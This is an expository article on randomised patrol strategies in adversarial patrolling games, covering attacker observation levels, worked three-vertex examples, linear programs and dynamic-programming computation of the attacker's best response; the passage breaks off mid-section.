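# Computing randomised patrol strategies against an attacker who watches: linear programs, gradient methods and the cost of the attacker's best response

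## The patrolling game and the value of a patrol

A patrolling game is a mathematical model of a guard who must protect more places than they can watch at once. The defender moves from place to place. The attacker picks a place and a time to attack, and needs some time there to finish. The attack fails if the defender arrives before it is complete. Alpern, Morton and Papadaki (2011), in *Patrolling games*, had in mind museum guards, city police, air marshals and inspectors in a container yard; other researchers have written about robots that patrol a fence. The aim is to compute a patrol strategy that minimises what even a well-informed attacker can gain.

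The subject belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, and to operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with scheduling and scarce resources.

### The rules

The defender moves on a directed graph, which is a set of points (vertices) joined by one-way connections (edges). A corridor that people can walk in both directions counts as two edges. Time runs in steps, and at each step the defender moves along one edge. An edge may lead from a vertex back to itself, which lets the defender stay there. A modeller can represent a road that takes four steps as four edges with three extra vertices along the way. This technique appears in *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* by Brázdil, Hliněný and colleagues (2015).

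Some of the vertices are targets. Each target t has a worth α(t), which the attacker gains from a successful attack there, and an attack duration d(t), the number of steps the attack takes. If the defender visits t within d(t) steps of the start of the attack, it captures the attacker, who gains nothing.

The attacker strikes at most once and may wait as long as it likes before doing so. The unlimited wait suits round-the-clock guarding, but Kůr, Musil and Řehák consider a game of fixed length sufficient for something like a ranger's eight-hour shift (*Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games*, 2025).

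The history, h, is the sequence of vertices the defender has visited so far. A defender's strategy, σ, assigns to every history a probability distribution over the vertices one edge from the defender's current position. An attacker's strategy, π, assigns to every history either a target to attack or the instruction to wait, and the attacker can attack only once. The attacker knows σ in full and, in the version most relevant here, sees every move the defender makes, but it does not know the outcome of the next random draw in advance. The defender learns of an attack only by reaching the target while the attack is under way.

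The value of a patrol depends on how the model times an attack. Brázdil and colleagues let the attacker strike a vertex the instant the defender leaves it, and count the d(t) steps from that departure. They have in mind cases like a drone patrolling military bases, where anyone on the ground can see it leave one base long before it reaches the next.

### Scoring a strategy

Write P(t | h) for the capture probability, the chance that the defender, having walked the history h, visits t within the next d(t) steps. An attacker who strikes t at that moment has an expected gain of

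α(t) × (1 − P(t | h)).

The attacker's best response to σ is the choice of target and moment that maximises its expected gain. To compare two strategies, a defender has to know the attacker's best response to each.

When all targets have the same worth, it is simplest to set α(t) = 1 and to speak only of capture probabilities. The protection of σ is then the probability that σ defeats an attacker who plays a best response. If the defender's route keeps bringing every situation round again, a patient attacker can wait for the most favourable one, and so

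protection(σ) = the smallest P(t | h) over all targets t and all histories h that can occur.

The value of the game is the highest protection that any strategy offers. Brázdil and colleagues proved that some strategy always attains it.

The defender receives the same payoff if the attacker waits forever as if the attacker is captured. Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni (2012) explain in *Patrolling security games* that if a capture were worth more, the defender might prefer a chance of capturing the attacker, at the risk of losing a target, to no attack at all, which nobody who runs a patrol wants.

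The patrolling game assumes that the attacker always comes, which might seem to exaggerate the danger, since attacks are rare in practice. Alpern and colleagues defend the assumption in two ways. First, they argue that there is no point in patrolling on any other assumption. Second, a defender can deter an attack by lowering the attacker's expected gain below what the attacker could get elsewhere, such as at another airport or museum. To find out how far a patrol can lower that gain, one has to solve the game in which the attack does come.

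### Why the defender randomises and moves first

Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus (2014), in *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling*, describe a closed fence 100 metres long, patrolled by four robots that each drive one metre per second. If the robots space themselves evenly and all drive the same way round, one of them passes every point every 25 seconds, and no other arrangement visits the least-visited point more often. But an attacker who needs 20 seconds to get through can start just after a robot has gone by and succeed every time. If the robots instead turn round now and then at random, no spot on the fence is certain to stay clear for 20 seconds, so the attacker risks being caught.

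The defender doesn't need to randomise if it can visit every target within the time an attack takes. For example, the same four robots on their fixed circuit catch every attacker who needs 25 seconds or more. The difficult cases are those where the defender can visit each target often enough to have a chance of catching the attacker, but not often enough to be certain.

The defender also moves first, settling on σ before the attacker chooses π. Game theorists call this a commitment game, or a Stackelberg game. The defender commits only to the probabilities, so the attacker may know that it turns left one time in three without knowing which way it will turn tonight. The assumption fits a patrol that runs for months while an observer outside can record its moves, and Basilico and colleagues argue that this observation makes the commitment credible.

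The patroller is not at a disadvantage for committing first to a strategy that the attacker knows. Basilico and colleagues apply to this game a theorem of von Stengel and Zamir, which shows that a player who commits to its best strategy does at least as well as it would in an equilibrium without commitment, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player would want to change alone.

When all targets have equal worth, or the players agree on what each is worth, the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. The defender can therefore predict that the attacker will respond to any σ with the attack that is worst for the defender, without knowing anything about the attacker's character. The defender scores σ by its minimum payoff over all attacks and chooses the σ with the largest minimum, which is a max-min problem.

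This reasoning assumes that the players' interests are opposed. If they value the targets differently, the attacker may prefer a target that the defender hardly minds losing, and the minimum is no longer the right forecast. In that case, Basilico and colleagues solve a separate optimisation problem for each pair of a target and a defender position, assuming each time that the pair is the attacker's best response, and keep the solution that is best for the defender. With 15 targets and 75 vertices, there are already 1,125 problems to solve.

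### Three vertices

Brázdil and colleagues work through a case small enough to solve by hand. It has three vertices, A, B and C, all targets of equal value, and the defender may move from any vertex to any other or stay put. The attack duration is 2, counted from the moment the defender leaves a vertex, so a defender unaware of the attack makes two moves before it is complete.

Let the defender choose each next vertex with probability 1/3, whatever has happened before. The attacker sees the current vertex and strikes somewhere, say at C. The defender's first move takes it to C with probability 1/3. With probability 2/3 the first move goes elsewhere, and then the second move reaches C with probability 1/3. The capture probability is

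1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9,

or about 0.556. The sum is the same for every target and at every moment, so the attacker gets nothing out of waiting or watching, and the protection of the uniform strategy is 5/9.

A defender could instead walk the fixed cycle from A to B to C and back to A. The attacker strikes A as the defender leaves it. The defender's next two moves are to B and C, and the third returns it to A one step too late, so the protection of the cycle is 0. If the attack duration were 3, the same cycle would catch every attack.

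Both strategies are memoryless, meaning that the next move depends only on the current vertex. Such a random process is called a Markov chain. It can be described by a square table in which each row corresponds to a current vertex and lists the probabilities of every possible next vertex, which add up to 1. One can find the chance of any later visit by multiplying the probabilities along each possible route and adding the results, as in the calculation of 5/9. Random patrols in the literature are typically Markov chains, according to *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025).

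The capture probabilities of a memoryless patrol fit into a table as well, with the defender's last vertex down the side and the attacker's target along the top. The worst-case capture probability is the smallest entry, and the paper *Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting* (2026) treats it in this way. For the uniform strategy all nine entries are 5/9. For the cycle they are:

| The defender has just left | Attack on A | Attack on B | Attack on C |
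|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Six of the nine attacks are certain to fail, and the average entry, 2/3, is higher than 5/9. The average doesn't help the defender, because the attacker chooses the entry.

The timing rule also matters here. If the two steps included the one in which the attacker observes, the defender would have only one move left to reach a target elsewhere, and the protection of the uniform strategy would drop from 5/9 to 1/3. Figures from different papers are comparable only when the papers count the steps of an attack in the same way.

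A defender can also do better than the uniform strategy, reaching about 0.618, by tracking whether the number of steps so far is odd or even.

Visiting every target with equal probability is even worse when the targets differ in value. Suppose that A is worth 2 and that B and C are worth 1 each. Against the uniform strategy, an attack on A has an expected gain of 2 × 4/9, or 0.889, while an attack on B or C has an expected gain of only 0.444. Among strategies that draw every move from one fixed distribution, the best visits A with probability 0.478 and B and C with probability 0.261 each. The expected gain is then 2 × 0.522² from attacking A and 0.739² from attacking B or C, both about 0.546, so the attacker does equally well at any target. Alpern and colleagues warn more generally against the rule of thumb that a patrol should be as random as possible and spend 1/n of its time at each of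 n targets.

### Guards who stand still, and linear programs

The first security games used in practice have a simpler defender. In the best-known application, police at Los Angeles International Airport used one to decide where to set up checkpoints. In these games, the defender draws an arrangement of guards at random, the attacker knows the probabilities but not the draw, and each side decides once.

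Take the last example again, with worths 2, 1 and 1, and let the defender post a single guard at one vertex for the whole length of the attack. The unknowns are the three probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C. Let z stand for the attacker's largest expected gain. The defender's task is to

- minimise z
- subject to z ≥ 2 × (1 − p_A), z ≥ 1 − p_B and z ≥ 1 − p_C,
- with probabilities that are not negative and add up to 1.

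This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and both sides of every constraint are sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, plus perhaps a constant. Adding the unknown z, with one constraint for each possible attacker action, is the standard way to write a max-min or min-max problem in this form. The solution is p_A = 0.6 and p_B = p_C = 0.2, which gives z = 0.8. Software solves very large linear programs quickly and finds the true optimum, because a linear program has no local optimum that is worse than the global one.

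The guard who stands still concedes 0.8, while the moving defender concedes 0.546 because it gets two draws in the time of one attack. But on most graphs the moving defender cannot jump from any vertex to any other, so the probabilities at one step limit what is possible at the next. The attacker can also now act in the middle of the defender's plan. Basilico and colleagues give this as the reason that the algorithms for checkpoint games do not carry over, since an attacker who may watch and wait without a deadline has infinitely many moments at which to decide. They cite earlier work by Gatti in which this option drastically improved the attacker's expected gain. The calculation also changes, because the probability of a visit within two moves contains products of the unknown probabilities.

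### Easy and hard problems

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Computers can usually solve these problems even for large inputs, and linear programming is one of them.

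The class NP contains the questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer given their names has only 44,850 pairs to check, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. It is still unknown whether such methods exist, that is, whether P equals NP. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ and, now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, ranks the question as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

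PSPACE, a class at least as large, contains every question that an algorithm can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Its hardest members, the PSPACE-complete problems, include many puzzles and board games. Kůr and colleagues cite a proof by Ho and Ouaknine that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a defender on a general graph can stop every attack. Researchers who compute patrols have therefore mostly either restricted the graph until an exact method works or accepted a good strategy without a guarantee that it is the best.

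### Where the model came from

Agmon, Kraus and Kaminka, at Bar Ilan University, took the first course. Earlier work on robot patrols had concentrated on how often the robots visit each point. In 2008, *Multi-Robot Perimeter Patrol in Adversarial Settings* added an attacker who knows the patrol scheme, and made the robots move randomly according to a single probability p. On a closed perimeter, one can then compute the chance of detection at every point as a function of p, and choose the p that maximises the lowest chance of detection. The later journal article does all of this in polynomial time. The method assumes a perimeter, and a team of robots that keep equal distances and all turn round together.

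In *Leader-Follower Strategies for Robotic Patrolling in Environments with Arbitrary Topologies*, Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni (2009) allowed any graph but kept a single patroller. Their 2012 article sets out the full game, with targets of unequal worth. They acknowledge that solving it takes much more computation than solving the perimeter game.

Alpern, Morton and Papadaki came from the theory of search games, in which a searcher looks for someone who hides. Their version first appeared as a working paper, *Optimizing randomized patrols* (2009). It differs from the other two in that neither player commits first and the attacker sees nothing of the patrol under way. A patrol is a walk of T steps, an attack is a vertex together with m consecutive steps, and each player chooses at random without knowing the other's choice. This symmetry allows a short proof that the value on a graph with n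 vertices lies between 1/n and m/n. The defender secures 1/n by picking a vertex at random and staying there. The attacker holds the defender to m/n by fixing the time and picking the vertex at random, because a patrol can visit at most m vertices in m steps.

For three vertices and an attack of two steps, the upper bound is 2/3. *Periodic Patrols on the Line and Other Networks* (Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki, 2018) shows that the defender attains it by starting at a random vertex and cycling through all three. The cycle covers two of the three vertices in any two successive steps, and an attacker who cannot see the defender cannot tell which one is left out. An attacker who can see the defender can always succeed against the same cycle.

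## What the attacker can see

As the fixed cycle shows, any figure for the protection a patrol gives depends on what the attacker is assumed to see, and this assumption varies between papers. Most of the literature uses one of six levels of observation. At every level, the attacker knows the defender's strategy σ.

- The attacker knows σ and sees nothing of the patrol itself. Yang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Patrol Security Game*, call this no visibility. The original game of Alpern and colleagues belongs here.
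- The attacker also watches one site and knows at each step whether the defender is there. This is local visibility. Alpern and Katsikas (2018), in *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, study such an attacker, and so do Diaz Alvarenga, Basilico and Carpin (2019), in *Delayed and Time-Variant Patrolling Strategies against Attackers with Local Observation Capabilities*.
- The attacker sees the defender's current vertex, wherever that is. Yang and colleagues call this full visibility and find it in the work of Basilico and colleagues and of Vorobeychik, An and colleagues, in *Computing Solutions in Infinite-Horizon Discounted Adversarial Patrolling Games*.
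- The attacker sees the whole history h. Brázdil and colleagues assume this.
- The attacker sees the history and also the next edge, as soon as the defender sets out along it. This is the assumption of Klaška, Kučera and Řehák (2020), in *Adversarial Patrolling with Drones*.
- The attacker sees all of this and the defender's internal memory too, the stored value with which some patrols keep track of their own past. Klaška, Kučera and colleagues (2021), in *Regstar*, score patrols against this attacker.

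An attacker can ignore what it sees, so extra information never hurts it. Moving down the list therefore never increases the protection a given patrol provides or the value of the game.

In the game of Alpern and colleagues, the attacker does not learn σ, but by von Neumann's minimax theorem this does not change the game's value.

If the defender is memoryless, its next move depends only on the current vertex, so an attacker who sees that vertex gains nothing by also knowing the history. The history can help when the defender's moves also depend on something else, such as whether the number of steps so far is odd. An attacker who has watched from the start and forgets nothing knows the whole history.

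Whether the attacker sees the next edge matters most when journeys are long. A drone that leaves for a base 20 minutes away shows its direction in the first minute, and the attacker gains nothing by waiting for it to land. If a modeller cuts the same journey into single steps, an attacker who sees only vertices learns the direction one step later, a delay that matters much more in a short attack than in a long one. A modeller can also add vertices to the graph to limit what the attacker learns. In one experiment by Klaška and colleagues, the drone flies between zones along narrow corridors, so the attacker can tell which zone comes next but not which target in it.

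In *Regstar*, Klaška and colleagues assume that the attacker can read a number stored in the robot's memory, because it is unclear whether a real attacker could and because the resulting score has an explicit formula. They prove that this score never exceeds the protection against an attacker who cannot see the memory, and that the two are equal under reasonable assumptions. Often the attacker does not need to read the memory. If it changes by a fixed rule, an attacker who knows the rule and has seen the whole route can work out the current value.

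*Energy as a Concealable State* (Mareddy, 2026) tries to hide a different part of the defender's condition, a drone's battery level. The drone has to return to base to recharge, and the attacker sees its path but not its battery. A drone moving towards its base is probably low on charge, so an attacker with a memory can guess when the targets will be exposed, and the drone might learn to disguise its timing. The experiments on this are unfinished. There is also some doubt about how much the drone can hide, because in the model every move uses one unit of energy and every step at the base adds a fixed amount. An attacker who knows these figures and the starting charge can calculate the battery level from the path. The disguise works only on an attacker who doesn't know one of the figures or forgets part of the path.

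### Three vertices at three levels

The value depends on what the attacker can see. In the example with three equal targets and an attack duration of 2, it is 2/3 if the attacker sees nothing, and the defender achieves this by cycling through all three vertices from a random start.

Brázdil and colleagues proved that if the attacker sees the defender's path, the value is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The defender attains it by choosing between A and C on even steps and between B and C on odd steps, and is less likely to choose C each time.

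If the attacker also sees the next move, the best possible protection is 1/2. The defender achieves this by always moving, going to each of the other two vertices with probability 1/2. If it has just left A for B, an attack on B fails, and an attack on A or C fails only if the defender's second move goes there, which has probability 1/2. No patrol does better, because after the first move at least two other targets remain and the defender's one remaining move can reach only one of them. The capture probabilities at those two targets add up to at most 1, so one of them is at most 1/2, and the attacker can tell which because it knows σ.

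Each of these patrols can also be scored against the attackers it was not designed for, as can the uniform strategy.

| The defender's strategy | Attacker sees nothing | Attacker sees the path | Attacker sees the path and the next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle from a random start | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd and even steps treated differently | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0 |
| Uniform | 5/9 | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| Never stay, random start | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
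| Best possible | 2/3 | 0.618 | 1/2 |

The odd-even patrol is optimal against an attacker who sees the path, but it gives no protection if the attacker can also see the next move. When the defender sets off for C on an even step, its following move can only go to B or C, so an attack on A is safe. The patrol that never stays put is optimal in both outer columns, because its next two vertices always differ and from a random start each vertex is among them with probability 2/3. It is not optimal in the middle column.

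An attacker who watches one site knows more than one who sees nothing and less than one who sees the path, so the value for these three vertices in that case lies between 0.618 and 2/3. Alpern and Katsikas also solved a triangle and found a value of 3/4, but they time the attack differently. Their attack lasts three periods and begins in a period when the attacker has already seen that the site is empty. The defender then has two moves, each with an even chance of reaching the site, so the probability of reaching it during the attack is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

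### One watched site

Watching a single site can help the attacker much more on other graphs. Alpern traces his interest in the question to New York in the 1970s, when the city put a uniformed policeman on every subway train. The policeman walked from the first car to the tenth and back again. A mugger who struck in an end car as soon as the policeman left had 17 periods without the policeman there.

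Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas (2019), in a later paper also called *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, solve the case of a base joined to n sites. A memoryless defender goes from the base to each site with probability p, otherwise stays, and returns to the base after every visit. An attack takes two periods, and the attacker already knows the site is empty in the first. The defender can therefore stop the attack only if it is at the base when the attack begins and goes to the attacked site next.

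The attacker's decision is how long to wait after the defender has left the site. In the first period of absence the defender is certain to be at the base, so an attack then fails with probability p. By the second period the defender may have gone off to another site. Given that it has not come back, it is at the base with probability (1 − np)/(1 − p), and an attack fails with probability

p × (1 − np)/(1 − p).

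This is smaller, so the attacker waits for the second period. The authors prove that this delay is optimal for every attack duration.

The defender now has to choose p. A large p means frequent visits, but it also means that the defender is seldom at the base when the attack starts. The best compromise has a capture probability of

2n − 1 − 2√(n(n − 1)).

For ten sites that is 0.026, while a defender whom the attacker cannot see achieves 0.1. As the number of sites grows, the ratio between the two approaches 4, and the best patrol stays at the base about half the times it could leave, to stay unpredictable. If the attack takes three periods, the defender loses much less by being watched, achieving 1/n against 3/(2n) for the hidden patrol, and it no longer matters when the attacker strikes.

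Part of this loss may come from the defender's lack of memory, since the comparison is between a memoryless patrol that the attacker can see and an unrestricted one that he can't. How much the attacker gains by watching also depends on the kind of patrol. In *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (2019), a defender sends many patrollers to a perimeter over time, and an attacker who watches his chosen spot gains very little. He gains even less as the defender's planning period grows relative to the time he can spend there, because seeing one patroller pass then tells him almost nothing about when the next will come. Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas attribute the difference between this result and theirs to the routes, which are unpredictable in their model but fixed in the perimeter model, where only the starting times vary.

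### How long the attacker will wait

Seeing the defender is most useful to an attacker who has time to wait for a good moment. Time helps even an attacker who sees nothing. Alpern and colleagues show that on a line of six vertices, with an attack that takes three steps, the defender's chance of catching the attacker falls from 1/2 to 3/8 when the game lasts five steps instead of three.

Most work on visible patrols has assumed that the attacker loses nothing by waiting, however long the wait. Vorobeychik and colleagues argue that even very patient attackers prefer to strike sooner, since delay makes capture more likely. They multiply the attacker's payoff by a discount factor γ for every step that passes, where γ = 1 means unlimited patience. Their Proposition 1 states that the patrol can be arbitrarily bad if the defender plans for unlimited patience and the attacker is impatient.

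The proof uses a simplified map of New York harbour, with a base, several targets and attacks that take one step. The two most valuable targets are worth 1 each. A patient attacker waits until the defender goes to one of them, then strikes the other and gains 1. If the defender never goes to either, the attacker strikes one of them immediately and also gains 1. Every patrol is equally bad against this attacker, so all of them count as optimal, including one that never leaves the base.

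When γ is 1/2, a defender who stays at the base still concedes 1, but one who goes to each of the two valuable targets with probability 1/2 concedes only 1/2. The attacker can either strike immediately and succeed with probability 1/2, or wait a step to see where the defender went and then collect a certain gain worth half as much.

In this example, raising the targets' values makes the difference between the two results grow without limit, but the ratio stays at 2, although Vorobeychik and colleagues say that it also grows without limit. If every target is worth 1,000 times as much, the attacker gains 1,000 in one case and 500 in the other. The proof therefore supports the proposition only for the size of the loss. A discount of one half per step is also severe when a step stands for a few minutes, and the patient attacker in the example has only a short wait.

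Klaška and colleagues, in their work on drones, describe a case where the attacker's wait is extremely long. Four targets form a square, each flight along a side takes one minute, an attack takes three, and the drone can recharge at one corner. If its battery were unlimited, the drone could fly to each neighbouring corner with probability 1/2 at every step, which gives the best possible protection, 1/2. With a battery that lasts two hours, the drone will eventually be at the corner opposite the charger with two minutes of flight left. It then has to fly straight to the charger, and an attack on the corner it has just left is certain to succeed. The protection against an attacker with unlimited patience is therefore 0, as it is for any other patrol. But the attacker would have to wait more than 10¹² years on average for the drone to be at that corner with so little battery left.

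They prove that in such cases the attacker can reach a certain level of expected gain against any patrol by waiting for a time proportional to the battery's capacity. The defender can arrange its patrol so that reaching a higher gain takes a time that grows exponentially with the capacity. In a second example, extending the battery life from two hours to three raises the estimated wait from 3 years to 3,750. They therefore measure protection only against attackers whose expected wait does not grow exponentially.

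A battery limit differs from discounting, which also covers an attacker who dislikes waiting ten minutes. For a large enough battery, some discount factor would give nearly the same value, but Klaška and colleagues know of no way to find it without first running their own algorithm. When there is no battery to run down, they regard unlimited patience as a harmless simplification because good opportunities come along quickly.

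### Attackers who have to learn the strategy

All the attackers so far know σ from the start. The usual justification is that they can watch the patrol until they have worked it out, but they may not have enough time. *A Patrolling Game for Adversaries with Limited Observation Time* (Asghar and Smith, 2018) models this learning as part of the game. The defender uses a memoryless strategy that the attacker does not know. The attacker watches for a limited time T and estimates the defender's probabilities from the moves it sees. The defender knows only the probability distribution of T.

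For every pair of a defender position and a target, the attacker then calculates an expected payoff and the variance of that estimate, which measures how uncertain it is. It looks for the pair with the highest value of

estimated payoff − Λ × variance,

where Λ stands for its aversion to risk. If the result is positive, it attacks that target when the defender is next at that position. Otherwise it leaves. With an estimated payoff of 0.4 and a variance of 0.05, an attacker with Λ = 5 would strike and one with Λ = 10 would give up.

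The defender can therefore protect its targets either by making attacks unlikely to succeed or by making the patrol so hard to learn that the attacker loses confidence and leaves. These aims conflict to some extent, because a patrol that is hard to attack may follow some edges almost every time, which an observer learns quickly. When Asghar and Smith optimised for both, the resulting patrol was less predictable. Their model is approximate because it calculates the attacker's uncertainty with a formula that holds for long observation, and because the defender assumes that any attack will be the worst one. The model has no penalty for watching, so the attacker always watches for as long as it can.

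*Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* describes a more recent attacker that has only a single short visit. The attacker is a neural network that starts with no information about the site or the patrol and trains while it observes. Once an attack begun at a given moment would have finished, the network can check whether it would have succeeded and train on the result. It does not strike in the first half of its time. After that, it becomes ready to strike when the estimated chance of still finding an opening drops below 0.999.

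In tests, this attacker faced teams of 1 to 12 robots on three maps, with time limits between 5 minutes and an hour. It outperformed simpler attackers, such as one that strikes as soon as a robot leaves a vertex. The tests also included an attacker who knows every random draw in advance. No real attacker could know this, but its result is the most that any attacker could have achieved.

### Whether to plan for the all-knowing attacker

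The main argument for assuming a very well-informed attacker is that it guarantees a minimum level of protection. A patrol with a protection of 1/2 against an attacker who sees everything has a protection of at least 1/2 against every weaker attacker. *The impact of adversarial knowledge on adversarial planning in perimeter patrol* (Agmon, Sadov and colleagues, 2008) describes the performance of such patrols as a lower bound in this sense. Klaška and colleagues consider the assumption particularly appropriate when the attacker's abilities are unknown and the defender must guarantee some level of protection.

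In the three-vertex example, a defender loses much more by underestimating what the attacker can see than by overestimating it. A defender who wrongly expects the attacker to see the next move uses the patrol that never stays put. This defender gets 0.5 instead of 0.618 if the attacker sees only the path, and does as well as possible if the attacker sees nothing. A defender who uses the odd-even patrol against an attacker who can see the next move gets 0 instead of 0.5.

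There is also evidence that the defender gains little from an attacker's incomplete knowledge of σ. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) prove in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* that in zero-sum security games, a defender who still optimises against a perfectly informed attacker does almost as well as possible against one who has made a reasonable number of observations. In these games the defender assigns guards to targets, and each observation is an independent draw of the whole assignment. The result does not automatically carry over to patrols, where each position depends on the one before and a defender with memory gives the attacker many more probabilities to learn.

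Part of the case against this model is that real attackers are different. *Adversarial Uncertainty in Multi-Robot Patrol* starts from the observation that a real attacker has some knowledge of the patrol, but not full knowledge. In work on security games where the attacker has to gather its own information, Vorobeychik and co-authors call the assumption of perfect knowledge simplistic, because surveillance is costly and risky and delays the attack. Assuming that the attacker always strikes also leaves out deterrence. Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas suspect that deterrence is why so many patrols wear uniforms, even though a uniform only helps the attacker in their model.

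A more serious problem arises when the assumed attacker is so strong that no patrol does well against it. In the harbour and battery examples, every patrol has a guarantee of 0, the same as a drone that never takes off. To choose between patrols by their guarantees, the defender has to assume a less patient attacker.

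## Computing the attacker's best response

To score a patrol, the defender has to find the attacker's best response, which is the attack that hurts the defender most. Programs that search for good patrols repeat this calculation many times. When Klaška and colleagues used *Regstar* to plan a patrol of 18 cash machines in Montreal, the largest version took 1,346 rounds of improvement on average, with at least one new score in each. They ran it from 100 starting points. The size of the patrols that such programs can plan depends mostly on how long it takes to compute one best response.

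### From paths to pairs

An attacker's strategy can be written as a table with one row for each path the defender might walk. Each row contains either a target or the instruction to wait. The graph with three vertices has 3 paths of one move from a given start, 59,049 of ten moves and nearly 3.5 billion of twenty. The attacker can wait as long as it likes, so the table has infinitely many rows.

The attacker can do without this table if the defender has a finite memory. Call the defender's vertex together with its current memory value a state. A memoryless defender has only one memory value, so its states are simply the vertices. The shortcut rests on four premises:

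- the defender's next move depends only on its state,
- the attacker knows the state,
- the patrol keeps returning to every state,
- waiting costs the attacker nothing.

If the patroller's next move depends only on the current state, so do the probabilities of all its later moves. The capture probability P(t | s) for a target t and the attacker's expected gain g(s, t) from striking t at that moment are therefore the same after every history that ends in state s. These gains fit into a finite table with a row for each state and a column for each target.

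The expected gain of any attacker strategy is a sum over the histories at which the attacker strikes, where each history contributes its probability times an entry of the table. The attacker strikes at most once, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, and the expected gain cannot exceed the largest entry.

A patient attacker can also reach the largest entry. Suppose it belongs to state s* and target t*. From any state, the defender has some chance, at least ε, of reaching s* within a fixed number of moves. The chance that it misses s* in m such periods in a row is at most (1 − ε)^m, which shrinks towards zero. The attacker can therefore wait for s*, which is certain to come, and then strike t*. The gain from a best response is

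the largest g(s, t) over all states s and targets t.

Kučera and Lamser, in *Regular Strategies and Strategy Improvement*, give this argument for patrols whose memory is updated by a fixed rule as the defender moves. Kůr and colleagues show that it also holds for other kinds of damage, as long as the damage depends only on the current state and the future. If the attacker also sees the next move, the table has a row for each edge between states instead of for each state, and the best response is an edge and a target.

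Some patrols do not return to every state. For example, a defender might start in an entrance hall, turn into the east or west wing with equal probability, and never leave that wing. If the attacker's best gain is 0.3 in the east wing and 0.7 in the west, a defender who starts in the hall concedes at least 0.5 on average, while one who starts in the east wing concedes only 0.3. Kučera and Lamser therefore find every closed group of states, meaning a group whose states can all be reached from one another and which the defender never leaves. They compute the attacker's best gain in each group and start the defender in the group with the smallest gain.

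The same table covers an attacker who loses something when captured. If every entry is negative, the only best response is to wait for ever. Kučera and Lamser prove that otherwise the best responses are the strategies that strike only at the best pairs and are certain to strike eventually. When the players value the targets differently, several pairs may be equally good for the attacker but not for the defender. In that case, Kučera and Lamser assume that the attacker chooses the pair that is best for the defender.

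The argument establishes that the best moment will come, but not how long the attacker must wait for it. In the battery example, the wait is far too long for any real attacker.

### The first-visit recursion

What remains is to fill in the capture probabilities. Let F_k(s, t) be the probability that the defender, leaving state s, reaches t for the first time on its k-th move, and let σ(s, s′) be the probability that it moves from s to s′. Then

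- F_1(s, t) is the sum of σ(s, s′) over the states s′ at t,
- F_k(s, t) is the sum of σ(s, s′) × F_{k−1}(s′, t) over the states s′ that are not at t,
- P(t | s) = F_1(s, t) + F_2(s, t) + … + F_{d(t)}(s, t).

The last line is a plain sum because the defender can reach t for the first time only once. Vorobeychik et al. and Yang et al. both compute capture probabilities this way.

For the uniform strategy on three vertices, F_1 is 1/3 and F_2 is 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, which add up to the familiar 5/9. The odd-even patrol is more interesting because it has a memory. It goes to C with probability 0.382 on every move, and otherwise to A on even moves and to B on odd ones. When the defender is about to make an even move, the recursion gives:

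| Target | First reached on move 1 | First reached on move 2 | Capture probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.618 | 0 | 0.618 |
| B | 0 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| C | 0.382 | 0.618 × 0.382 = 0.236 | 0.618 |

A and B change places before an odd move. Every entry is the same, so the attacker has no reason to prefer any target or moment.

For each target and each value of k, the recursion uses every edge once. The work is therefore about

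number of targets × number of edges × attack duration

multiplications. On three fully connected vertices, with an attack duration of 2, that makes 3 × 9 × 2 = 54.

One could instead list every path on which the attack succeeds and add up the probabilities. On ten fully connected vertices with an attack duration of 10, there are 9¹⁰ such paths, about 3.5 billion, for each starting vertex and target. The recursion needs 10 × 100 × 10 = 10,000 multiplications for all starting vertices and targets together. It needs far fewer because paths that reach the same state after the same number of moves have the same future, so it can treat them as one from there on. *Automatic Synthesis of Efficient Regular Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Klaška, Kučera and colleagues, 2018) expresses the attacker's gain as this sum over paths, then uses the recursive method, called dynamic programming,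 to evaluate it in polynomial time.

The attacker's best response takes longer to compute when the defender has memory. If the defender has m memory values at every vertex, each edge of the graph becomes m² edges between states.

Long roads also slow the computation if the modeller cuts them into single steps. For the Montreal cash machines, this would add more than 3,000 vertices. *Regstar* keeps the long edges and handles the possible travel times in increasing order, so the amount of computation depends on the number of different travel times, not their length. It also works backwards from the target, which gives the capture probability for every starting edge in one pass. Klaška and colleagues state a higher bound on the running time than the product above, partly because the same pass computes how each capture probability changes with the defender's choices. In the Montreal experiments,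 one round of improvement took about 0.02 seconds with one memory value per vertex and 0.9 seconds with four, roughly fifty times as long for sixteen times as many edges.

The recursion needs only a small change if the defender can overlook an attack. If each visit to the target reveals the attack with probability β, paths through the target stay in the sum, with their probability multiplied by 1 − β at each visit. With β = 0.9, a defender following the uniform patrol catches the attacker with probability 0.3 on each move, and the protection falls from 5/9 to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

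### When the damage grows with time

Some attacks do not succeed or fail at a fixed moment. Kůr and colleagues give the examples of a fire and a hole in a fuel tank, where the damage grows until the defender arrives. The entry for a state and a target is then the damage per step times the expected time until the defender's next visit. That time, H(s, t), satisfies

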